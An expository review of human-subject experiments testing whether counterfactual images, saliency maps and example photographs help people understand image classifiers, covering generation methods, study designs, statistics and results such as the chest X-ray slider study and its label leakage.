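# Human-subject studies of counterfactual images as explanations of image classifiers

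## Counterfactual images and what it means to understand a classifier

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that an image classifier labels differently from the original. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a bird species, or "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest X-ray. The network computes its label using millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers does not tell anyone why a particular picture got a particular label. Explanation methods try to show why. Counterfactual explanations go back to a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues to explain a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

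To test whether counterfactual images help people, researchers show them to one group and something else to another, give both groups a task, and compare the scores. The choice of task matters because a person can understand a classifier in one sense but not in another.

### One photograph, three explanations

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) open *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* with a photograph of a Crested Auklet, a small dark seabird with a tuft on its forehead, and ask why their network labelled it an auklet rather than a Red Faced Cormorant. They had trained the network on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which covers 200 species, and it labelled 79.4% of the test photographs correctly. For each photograph, the network computes one number per species, the *class score* (many papers call the raw version a logit). A standard formula turns the 200 scores into probabilities that add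 up to one, and the species with the highest score becomes the label.

A *saliency map* is a heatmap of the photograph that marks the parts that counted most for the label. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method, which calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score of a class and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Goyal and colleagues suggest that such a map of the auklet may highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. The cormorant shares many of these features, so the map doesn't show which of them decided between the two birds. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with X-rays. Pneumonia appears as a haze in the lung, and a heatmap shows a layperson where the haze is but not that the haze is what matters.

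An *example-based explanation* consists of real photographs with their labels or the classifier's outputs. For the auklet, it might be a grid of seabird photographs ordered by auklet score, from near-certain auklets to near-certain cormorants. The viewer compares the photographs. This requires only the classifier and a collection of photographs, so a more elaborate method is hard to justify unless it works better.

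The counterfactual image, finally, is the auklet photograph with just enough changed for the network to output "cormorant". Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, give the definition in a form that most of the field would accept. Let x₀ be the original, C the classifier, d a measure of distance between images and y the target class. The counterfactual is then the image x′ that makes

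d(x′, x₀) as small as possible, subject to C(x′) = y and q(x′) ≥ ε,

where q(x′) is the probability of meeting such an image among real members of the target class and ε is a threshold. The last condition is there to keep out adversarial examples, images with changes too faint for the eye that flip the label all the same. As Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, point out, such noise does not show a viewer whether the classifier has picked up the right features. They ask three things of a counterfactual image: that the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability, that it looks like a natural image, and that it stays close to the original.

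### Swapping regions between two photographs

Goyal and colleagues take the alteration from a second photograph. The auklet photograph is the *query image*, I. They pick a photograph that the network labels as a cormorant, the *distractor image*, I′, and look for a region of I′ that would push the network towards "cormorant" if it replaced a region of I.

First they cut the network in two. The front part, the feature extractor f, turns a photograph into a coarse grid of cells, 7 by 7 in the bird network, with 512 numbers in each cell that summarise what the network has detected around that spot. The back part, the decision part g, takes the whole grid and computes the class scores. All the swapping happens between f and g:

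f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of 49 zeros and ones, one for each cell of the auklet's grid. A zero keeps the auklet's cell and a one replaces it. P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the cormorant's cells so that any of them can land in any position, and ∘ is cell-by-cell multiplication. If the auklet's beak is in cell 18 and the cormorant's is in cell 25, P moves the cormorant's cell 25 to position 18, a has a one only at position 18, and the result is the auklet's grid with the cormorant's beak in it.

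There are about 2.8 million ways to choose just two simultaneous swaps on such a grid, so Goyal and colleagues search greedily. They try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, run g on each result and keep the swap that raises the cormorant's score most. They then search again from the edited version, leaving out the swaps already made, and repeat until the cormorant's score exceeds the auklet's. On the birds this took 5.3 swaps on average when the distractor came from a similar-looking species and 7.4 when it came from a random one.

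The swap changes only numbers inside the network, so this procedure does not produce a photograph of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. Goyal and colleagues pasted regions together into composite pictures for their illustrations, and some look poor because the two birds hold different poses. Participants in their experiment saw the two real photographs, each with a marked region, and had to imagine the exchange. *SCOUT* (2020), another region-based method, darkens everything except the relevant regions, so that learners cannot use the rest of the picture.

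The regions marked in *region-swapped counterfactuals* may correspond only loosely to what happened in the network, which matters when judging studies that use them. The bird illustrations show only the first and strongest swap, although flipping the label took five or more. The cells are also coarse, and in a deep network each one draws on a far wider area than the forty-ninth of the picture it covers. The regions also depend on the comparison. When Goyal and colleagues changed the distractor photograph but kept its species, the search picked the same spot on the query bird 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the species. The regions should change with the species, since "why not a cormorant?" has a different answer from "why not a gull?".

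A more serious problem is that the search uses only the score, so it can replace a wing with a head. The two marked regions fell on the same body part only 20% of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a second term to the search that favours swaps between matching parts. A separate network, which learned without labels to group similar-looking pieces of images, estimates how likely two cells are to hold the same part. The search can also draw on several distractor photographs, so that one awkward pose does not limit the choice. The score still comes from the original classifier, but viewers now see the most convincing swap among the sensible ones, which would make a classifier that really did confuse wings with heads look more reasonable than it is.

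### Generating a new picture

*Generated counterfactuals* do give the viewer a finished picture, and there are three main ways of making one that matter for the experiments.

Mertes and colleagues use a GAN, which trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. Their starting point, CycleGAN, trains two such pairs at once. Applied to the birds, one generator would redraw auklets as cormorants and the other would redraw them back, and a penalty for any difference between the original and the final image keeps the pose and background in place. CycleGAN alone can't explain a classifier, because the classifier plays no part in its training. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a loss term that grows with the gap between the classifier's output for the generated image and full certainty in the other class. In their work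 on X-rays, the plain CycleGAN changed the classifier's label for 37.75% of images, and the version with the extra term changed it for 94.68%. The plain version had learned how healthy and sick lungs differ, which is not necessarily how the classifier tells them apart.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generate counterfactual images with the classifier itself instead of a separate generator. Their classifier is an invertible network, which turns an image x into a list of features z and can be run backwards to recover x exactly. The class score is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, wᵀz + b. Adding a multiple α of the weight vector w to z changes the score by exactly α wᵀw, and running the network backwards on the new features produces the counterfactual image. Varying α in both directions gives a row of images that change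 gradually from one class to the other, for example from an auklet to a cormorant.

Augustin and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. They add noise to the original photograph for only 100 of a possible 200 steps, so that its layout survives. The model then removes the noise, and at each step they nudge the image in the direction that raises the target class's score, with a penalty for moving away from the original. For ordinary classifiers, this nudge produces hardly any visible change. They therefore take nudges from a second classifier, one that adversarial noise does not easily fool, and adjust their direction to lie within a fixed angle of the nudges from the classifier being explained. This improves the pictures a great deal, but a viewer can no longer be sure which classifier produced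 a given feature, such as the cormorant's beak.

Diffusion has since become a major direction in the field, as Zeng and colleagues note, and in 2026 Sevellec and colleagues moved on to flow matching, which learns a direct path from an image of one class to an image of another. Most of this work aims for speed and realism. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that realism is the wrong goal, because an unrealistic image that correctly exposes a classifier's reliance on the background is more useful than a realistic one that hides it. They add that even a realistic image can exploit a quirk in how the classifier behaves around one photograph, and a viewer who generalises from that quirk will be wrong about other images. A study that finds no benefit may therefore have tested a bad image generator, and researchers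 need to check the images against the classifier before concluding that counterfactual images don't help.

### What a study can measure

Experimenters have set participants five kinds of task, and the word "understanding" gets attached to all of them.

| Outcome | What participants do, with the seabirds | What a high score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Guess which label the classifier will give a new photograph | Knowledge of the classifier's behaviour |
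| Feature relevance | Decide whether the beak, the crest or the background influences the label | Knowledge of what the classifier relies on |
| Detection of a faulty model | Judge whether the classifier is fit for use | Knowledge of the classifier and of birds together |
| Category learning | Name the species in new photographs without any help | Knowledge of birds |
| Ratings | State how clear, satisfying or trustworthy the explanation seems | The participant's impression |

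In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) sorted the quantitative measures in 32 papers, excluding ratings, and reached a similar division. Each measure concerned the true boundary between the categories, the model's boundary, or the model's errors, which lie where the two boundaries differ.

Suppose that the training photographs showed auklets mostly on open water and cormorants mostly on cliffs, and that the classifier learned to rely on the background. Ana has studied a field guide and can name both species without a mistake. When she sees an auklet on a cliff, she predicts that the classifier will output "auklet", but it outputs "cormorant". Ben has never studied the birds, but he has looked at a dozen counterfactual images in which the bird stays the same and the water turns to rock. He predicts the classifier's labels almost perfectly and identifies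 the background as the relevant feature, but he can't name an auklet drawn on a white page. Ana would pass a category-learning test and fail a forward-prediction test on birds in unusual places, while Ben would do the reverse. Goyal and colleagues used a category-learning test when they evaluated their marked regions by teaching people to tell species apart.

Ben may still not notice that anything is wrong with the classifier. To call it faulty, he has to know that a cliff is not part of a cormorant, and he can't learn that from pictures derived from the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about what people already know of the task, explanations can improve their understanding of the model's decision boundary but not of its errors. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that even people who knew a model was biased judged it fit for deployment.

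A person can also do well on feature relevance and badly on forward prediction, even though these two tasks look the most alike in the table. For example, they may know that the beak and the background both influence the label, but not which one determines it when they conflict. It is also easy to do well on forward prediction without understanding the classifier. A bird expert who named every bird correctly would match the label of Goyal and colleagues' real network on 79.4% of the test photographs without knowing anything about the network. An explanation can also give the answer away (label leakage).

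Ratings have no right answer. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, used tables of data, such as credit records, instead of images, and asked 167 participants to answer questions such as "Is the provided explanation satisfying?" on a four-point scale. Someone who likes the cliff pictures but wrongly concludes from them that the classifier relies on beaks could still give the top rating.

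### The statistics in plain words

Participants' scores are interpreted against two baselines. The *chance level* is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. A group that scores well below chance has probably learned something wrong from its explanation, rather than nothing. The *comparison condition* is what the other participants see instead of counterfactual images: no explanation, saliency maps or real examples. No explanation is by far the easiest of these to outperform.

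In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees only one kind of explanation. Mertes and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. In a *within-subjects* design, every participant sees every kind. This takes fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison, but participants carry what they learned about the classifier in the first round into the second.

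The *p-value* is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Some papers instead report 1 − p as a confidence level. The "87% confidence" that Goyal and colleagues report for one comparison corresponds to a p of about 0.13, which is above the usual threshold. With enough participants even a trivial difference becomes significant, so a small p does not mean a large benefit.

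An *effect size* measures how large the benefit is and does not depend on the number of participants. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of the individual scores. If one group averages 75% and the other 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The measure r, often reported with tests that rank the participants, runs from 0 for no difference towards 1, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

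*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Mertes and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. They assumed that the kind of explanation would account for 4% of the variation in the outcomes, which gave 37 people for each of their three conditions, and recruited 122 to allow for dropouts. At 80% power, a comparison of two groups needs about 64 people in each to detect a medium effect and nearly 400 to detect a small one. With 20 in each group, a study would miss a medium effect about two times in three, so a null result from it is poor evidence that the images do not help.

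## What saliency maps and real example images achieve without counterfactuals

Many studies compare counterfactuals with saliency maps. If the maps don't help people, outscoring a group that saw them is no harder than outscoring a group that saw no explanation, and if the maps mislead people, it is easier. Several experiments have tested saliency maps and real example images without counterfactuals. The main ones used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters. These networks were designed between about 2014 and 2016, so newer kinds of classifier may behave differently.

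### Saliency maps against no maps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested forward prediction on 64 people with a technical background. Their classifier was VGG16, a 2014 design, retrained to find 20 kinds of object in photographs. It gave a separate yes or no for each kind, because a photograph can contain several objects. Participants looked at 14 new photographs, seven for cats and seven for horses, and guessed whether the network would report the animal. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples from the training set. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three.

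The researchers then varied two additions to the examples independently, which gave four groups. Half of the participants saw a saliency map beside each example, and half saw a chart of the network's ten highest class scores. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the network's output back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to predict, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

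People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The standard deviation was about 11 points, so this is a medium effect (d of roughly 0.5), but on 14 photographs a gain of 5.6 points is less than one extra correct answer per person. With about 32 people in each group, a study detects an effect of this size only around half the time, and barely significant effects from small studies tend to shrink in replications. The charts of class scores made no significant difference (p = 0.169).

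These percentages are lower than a simple rule would have achieved. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so anyone who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known this proportion, but their lower scores show how little the explanations had taught them about the network's behaviour. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not fully balance the order of the photographs, so the differences between these three outcomes are tentative.

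The maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed features that they thought the network was sensitive to. Of the features listed by people with maps, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears and outlines. The figure was 54.6% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Nobody checked whether the network used features such as the legs, so the lists show what participants paid attention to, but not whether they understood the network. A heatmap also can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as its contrast. When the network misses a horse, the map is nearly blank because the network found little evidence of a horse to highlight. A counterfactual image could explain such a miss by adding what the network failed to find.

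Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, used a simpler classifier so that saliency maps would be more likely to help. They retrained ResNet18, a small network, to classify photographs as containing a bus or a train, and recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning. For the model selection task, they also trained a faulty version on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' answers and confidence, then judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new ones. They also chose a network for three deployment scenarios. In the other task, which the paper calls counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether the first network would change its answer after a large random block of the photograph was blurred. The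 study used no counterfactual images, because nobody searched for a change that would flip the label.

Participants saw one of three kinds of map or none. SmoothGrad averages the pixel-by-pixel maps of many noisy copies of a photograph. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap of the regions that supported the label. The third kind, the "oracle", was an artificial map that the researchers made with simple rules so that its highlighting would point to the right answer. For model selection, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated which network was right. Each kind of map appeared either only with the 32 examples or also with the test photographs.

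| Map | Where it appeared | Model selection | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps at the threshold of 0.0083, which Im and colleagues had lowered from 0.05 to allow for six comparisons. The closest result, at p = 0.010, was that SmoothGrad maps on the test photographs lowered model selection accuracy by 19 points. But the 43 participants were split into seven groups of about six, and comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a very large effect, with a d of about 1.8. The published p-values also appear to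 treat every answer as if it came from a different person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. So the study is poor evidence that maps have no effect. It is more informative about how hard maps are to read, since the oracle maps showed the correct answer and people who had them during the model selection test still got a quarter of the questions wrong.

The paper concludes that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but its results support this only for the oracle maps and only in one task. In model selection, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses, compared with 16.7% of people without maps and 12.5% of people with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. In the blurring task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed the simplest pattern, that the network never changed a "no" to a "yes", compared with 12.5% of people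 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Maps seem to have led people to focus on individual pictures and miss the pattern across them, though the group without maps again had only about six people.

### Studies that compare maps only with other maps

A larger and more recent experiment can't show whether maps help, because every participant saw them. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 166 graduates in information technology, each of whom saw GradCAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation maps. LIME hides parts of a picture and marks those that affect the output. Guided Backpropagation traces positive contributions back to the pixels, producing something like an outline drawing. The classifier, ResNet50, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday objects, animals and scenes. For each of 12 categories,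 participants studied three photographs with maps, estimated what percentage of that category the network would classify correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

People with GradCAM misjudged the network's accuracy by 18 points on average, significantly less than people with Guided Backpropagation (20 points) or LIME (21 points). The three groups' error rates on individual photographs ranged from 37% to 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. But networks of this type classify about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so unless the researchers balanced the right and wrong cases, someone who always expected the network to be right would have made fewer errors than any group.

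Although GradCAM had helped participants most, their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three kinds of map, and Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures of map quality. Researchers often use such measures because they need no participants. GradCAM's presentation also gave it an advantage, because its heatmap lay over a clearly visible photograph while Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Kares and colleagues tried to compensate by placing the original photograph above every map.

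Experiments from 2026 follow the same pattern. *MorphoSHAP* asked 43 people to name an object from a heatmap and a masked photograph, and compared four ways of making the map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* asked 200 people which of the objects in a photograph a heatmap pointed to, with and without the paper's correction to the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* asked 65 graduate students to rate whether maps gave enough information and inspired trust. These designs can identify which map is easier to read or more appealing, but they don't test whether people who have seen a map know more about the classifier than people who haven't.

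### Nearest neighbours on familiar objects and on dog breeds

One large study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), compared real photographs with saliency maps. The classifier was ResNet-34, which labels 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Each question showed a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and the participant judged whether the label was right. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three random photographs that the network had confidently and correctly put in that category. The 320 lay participants who passed the quality checks each worked with one kind of help throughout and answered 30 scored questions. About half of them worked on ImageNet and the others on Stanford Dogs, a subset of 120 breeds.

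One group saw only the confidence score. Two others also saw a saliency map, one group's made by GradCAM and the other's by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. A fourth saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three *nearest neighbours*, the training photographs of the predicted category that most resembled the question photograph in the network's internal features.

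| Help besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and salient-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, GradCAM added almost nothing to the confidence score and did no better than a heatmap unrelated to the classifier. Nearest neighbours significantly outscored both kinds of heatmap, with a d of about 0.5 against GradCAM. They beat the confidence score alone by a similar margin, but the paper does not report that difference as significant. On the dog images, however, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

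All of these scores depend on the mix of photographs. The network had labelled a third of the images correctly, another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial images, all of which it got wrong. Because two-thirds of the labels were false, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the remaining answers by how often each kind of case occurs in the full datasets. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People given the confidence score reached 84.79%, and the best heatmap result was 88.77%. On the dogs, the rule scored 81.14%, people given the confidence score or a heatmap scored lower, and people given nearest neighbours scored highest, at 82.88%. So with this weighting, nearest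 neighbours did not lower people's accuracy on ordinary dog photographs. The harm came largely from the adversarial images, where any explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

A likely reason is that most explanations, including nearest neighbours, made people accept labels more readily, which helps when the network is usually right and hurts when it is always wrong. A layperson could spot some errors from the neighbours. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But when it confused two breeds, such as a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost the same as the dog being judged. The selection method makes this worse because it picks the members of the wrong breed that most resemble that dog. The heatmaps marked a broad area of the body and did not help either.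 This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of a model's errors unless the people already know something about the task.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The six given nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five given GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The gap was in the same direction as before, but the groups were very small.

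Two other studies tested how examples affect people's judgments of a classifier. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, in which participants judged a classifier's mistakes as more correct when they also saw similar past cases. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, added examples to QuickDraw, an online game in which a network tries to recognise users' sketches, and collected responses from 1,150 users. When the network failed to recognise a sketch, some users saw normative examples, which are typical drawings of what they had meant to draw. Others saw comparative examples, which are drawings of other things that resembled their sketch. Users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its abilities more highly. Comparative examples did not always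 have these effects, and the researchers suggest that they may have exposed the network's limitations. Comparative examples are more like counterfactual images, because both show what else the picture could have been. A lower opinion of the network may be more accurate, but the study measured users' impressions, not their ability to predict the network's output.

### Real photographs against synthetic images

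Real photographs have also outperformed images that an algorithm made specifically to explain a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared real photographs with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to excite one of a network's internal detectors as strongly as possible. Participants saw reference images for one detector in Inception V1, some that excited it strongly and some that hardly excited it, and then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten participants scored close to the 50% chance level without reference images, 82% with synthetic ones and 92% with real photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs than with synthetic images.

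A second experiment with 23 people replicated the ranking and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When the references increased from one strongly activating image to nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, scores rose from 73% to 91% with real photographs and from 64% to 72% with synthetic pictures.

This result concerns single detectors, not the labels that a classifier gives. The new photographs also came from the extremes, with one activating the detector about as much as any photograph could and the other hardly at all. Real references may have had an advantage because the questions used real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how networks behave on real photographs, which is also true of most uses of counterfactual images. Unlike a feature visualisation, a generated counterfactual has the advantage of changing only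 part of a picture while keeping most of it constant. Only a direct comparison can show whether that is more useful than a set of good photographs.

A later version of the task shows why that comparison needs a group with no explanation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether 323 online participants could predict how covering up a region of a photograph would change a detector's response. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar design. In its 42-person pilot, the control group, which saw no reference images, answered 83% of the questions correctly from the photographs alone. Without that group, a high score among participants who saw visualisations would have looked like evidence that the visualisations helped.

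### The comparisons a counterfactual study needs

Counterfactual images first need to be compared with no explanation, because a method can beat saliency maps and still leave people worse off than they were unaided. In Im and colleagues' model selection task, people scored 67.8% without an explanation. A counterfactual method that scored 60% would have beaten the SmoothGrad maps on the test photographs by 11 points, but people would still have done better with no explanation. Mertes and colleagues compared generated X-rays with heatmaps from LIME and LRP but had no group without explanations, so their results leave open whether the X-rays were better than no explanation.

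Participants without explanations should do the same practice and see the same test pictures as everyone else, because otherwise the study measures the benefit of practice.

The next group sees only the classifier's outputs, meaning its label and confidence for each practice picture. A counterfactual image always carries some of this information, because the viewer learns that the original got one label and the altered version another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the best heatmap result was 8 points above the automatic rule, while people who saw only the label and confidence score were 4 points above it. Comparing heatmaps only with the automatic rule would have credited the heatmaps with all 8 points. Outputs are not always a strong baseline, however, because class scores did not help significantly in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study.

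Real photographs are the hardest baseline for counterfactual images to beat, but the comparison is fair only if both groups see the same number of images. A row of eight generated pictures for each query image gives a viewer far more to look at than one photograph, and Borowski and colleagues found that adding images alone could raise scores by 18 points. The real photographs should come with the classifier's output and include both classes, since a counterfactual image shows both sides of the decision. Sixt and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, a grid of real images arranged by the classifier's output, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' neighbours came only from the class the network had chosen.

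## Predicting what the classifier will say

In one test of forward prediction, participants scored much higher with generated counterfactuals than with heatmaps. In a similar test by largely the same researchers, counterfactuals were not significantly better than no explanation. Participants in both tests could see the explanation of an image while guessing the classifier's output for that image, so a high score does not necessarily reflect much understanding.

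### Chest X-rays with a slider

For their comparison with heatmaps, Mertes and colleagues trained AlexNet, a 2012 network design, to label chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "normal". They used 14,863 images from a public competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. They left out X-rays with other abnormalities, so the classifier only had to tell cloudy lungs from clear ones. It labelled 91.7% of the test images correctly. More accurate pneumonia classifiers exist, but Mertes and colleagues did not try to improve theirs, because they wanted to see whether explanations also help people understand a classifier's mistakes.

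The participants were native English speakers recruited through Clickworker, a paid-task platform, who had passed a quiz on the instructions. Four were excluded because they never looked at the explanations or gave nonsensical answers. Of the remaining 118, eight had any experience in health care. One group saw counterfactual images, one saw LIME heatmaps and one saw LRP heatmaps.

Each participant worked through 12 X-rays, six showing pneumonia and six showing healthy lungs. The classifier had labelled three of each kind correctly and three incorrectly. Within each of these four sets of three, its confidence was about 80% for one image, 90% for another and 100% for the last. A slider beside each X-ray gradually turned the original into the counterfactual image or laid the heatmap over it.

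For every X-ray, participants first gave their own diagnosis. Mertes and colleagues wanted them to keep their own reasoning separate from the AI's, because participants in a ten-person pilot study had tended to project their reasoning onto the AI. Participants then guessed the AI's diagnosis, rated their confidence in the guess from 1 to 7, and were shown the AI's actual diagnosis. Anyone who guessed at least eight of the 12 correctly earned a bonus. At the end, participants described in their own words what they thought the AI focused on, and filled in questionnaires.

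The counterfactual group did better on almost everything. The paper gives the percentages of correct guesses only as bars in a chart, but its text reports the effect sizes:

| Outcome | Advantage over LRP (d) | Advantage over LIME (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's diagnosis | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the AI looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in the guesses | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
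| Trust in the AI | 0.58 | Not significant |

A d of 1.5 is nearly twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 93% of the counterfactual group did better than the average person with a heatmap. The counterfactual group's extra confidence was limited to its correct predictions. The trust ratings were less informative, since people with LIME heatmaps trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did but were far worse at predicting its output.

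Mertes and colleagues left out every guess that a participant made without moving the slider, which makes these scores harder to interpret. The scores cover only guesses made after looking at an explanation, and participants may have skipped the heatmaps more often than the counterfactual images.

The selection of X-rays makes 50% a meaningful chance level. A perfect diagnostician who assumed that the AI was also perfect would have matched it on only six of the 12 images, as would someone who always answered "pneumonia". To do better, participants needed information about how the AI had judged each X-ray, and the counterfactual slider could provide it without teaching them anything about how the AI works.

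### How the slider can give the answer away

In this design, the slider itself can cause label leakage. Suppose the AI has mistaken a healthy lung for one with pneumonia. Maria, in the counterfactual group, moves the slider and sees the lung become clearer. A counterfactual image always shows what would have made the AI give the other answer, so she can infer that the AI said "pneumonia". If the lung had become cloudier, the AI would have said "normal". Maria can apply this rule to all 12 X-rays without any idea why the AI was wrong about this one.

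Tom has the same X-ray with a LIME heatmap, which marks the five patches that counted most towards the AI's answer. The patches cover parts of the lungs, but they look much the same whether or not the AI found haze there. Mertes and colleagues point out that signs of a clear lung occur in the same places as signs of a cloudy one. A heatmap could also mark evidence against the answer, but the researchers removed this because it had confused people in the pilot study. So Tom sees no haze in the marked patches and wrongly guesses that the AI said "normal".

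Several details of the method make Maria's rule easier to use. Training pushed the generators towards images that the classifier would put in the other class with full certainty, so the changes were strong and easy to see. They flipped the classifier's label for 99.77% of the test X-rays of normal lungs and 87.19% of those of cloudy lungs. Even when an image didn't change the label, participants could have inferred the AI's diagnosis from it, because one generator always adds cloudiness and the other always removes it. Participants also learned the AI's diagnosis after every guess, so someone who had not understood the rule from the instructions could have worked it out from the first few X-rays.

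This is an inference from the design of the study, which did not examine how participants arrived at their guesses. Mertes and colleagues instead think it helped participants to see how much opacity the AI had found. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the change in opacity is what reveals the answer.

The best evidence that participants learned something about the classifier comes from their descriptions of it, which they wrote after the 12 guesses, when they could no longer read the answer off the slider. Two annotators gave one point for naming cloudiness as the sign of pneumonia and one for naming clarity as the sign of a healthy lung, with half a point for vaguer answers about contrast. They disagreed on 21 of the 236 answers, and a third annotator settled those. The counterfactual group scored significantly higher than both heatmap groups. Participants with heatmaps often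 named locations instead, and one wrote that the AI looked at the spine, the heart, the abdomen and the armpits.

This gap is about half as large as the gap in the guesses, as one would expect if the guesses reflected both learning and leakage. But describing a classifier is also a different task from predicting it. Someone can know that the AI looks for cloudiness without knowing how much cloudiness leads it to label an image "pneumonia", which they would need to know to predict its errors. The scoring also assumed that the classifier relied on opacity, because its training images were labelled that way. The generated images support this assumption, since they mainly altered the opacity of the lungs and usually changed the classifier's label.

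### Separating the explained pictures from the test pictures

The obvious remedy is to explain some pictures and test people on others. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made this one of four requirements for a fair test of *simulatability*, how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. The other three are a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations, an equal mix of the model's right and wrong answers, and a rule that participants answer every question. Mertes and colleagues met the last two, but they tested people on the same pictures they explained and had no baseline without explanations.

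Their design did have a precedent in an influential 2017 proposal for human tests of explanations, which, as Hase and Bansal recount, had people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. One can also defend it by arguing that an explanation should at least make clear which answer it explains, and a heatmap that looks the same for "pneumonia" and "normal" does not. But people who use a classifier can already see its answer, and they want an explanation to help them anticipate its answers to other pictures.

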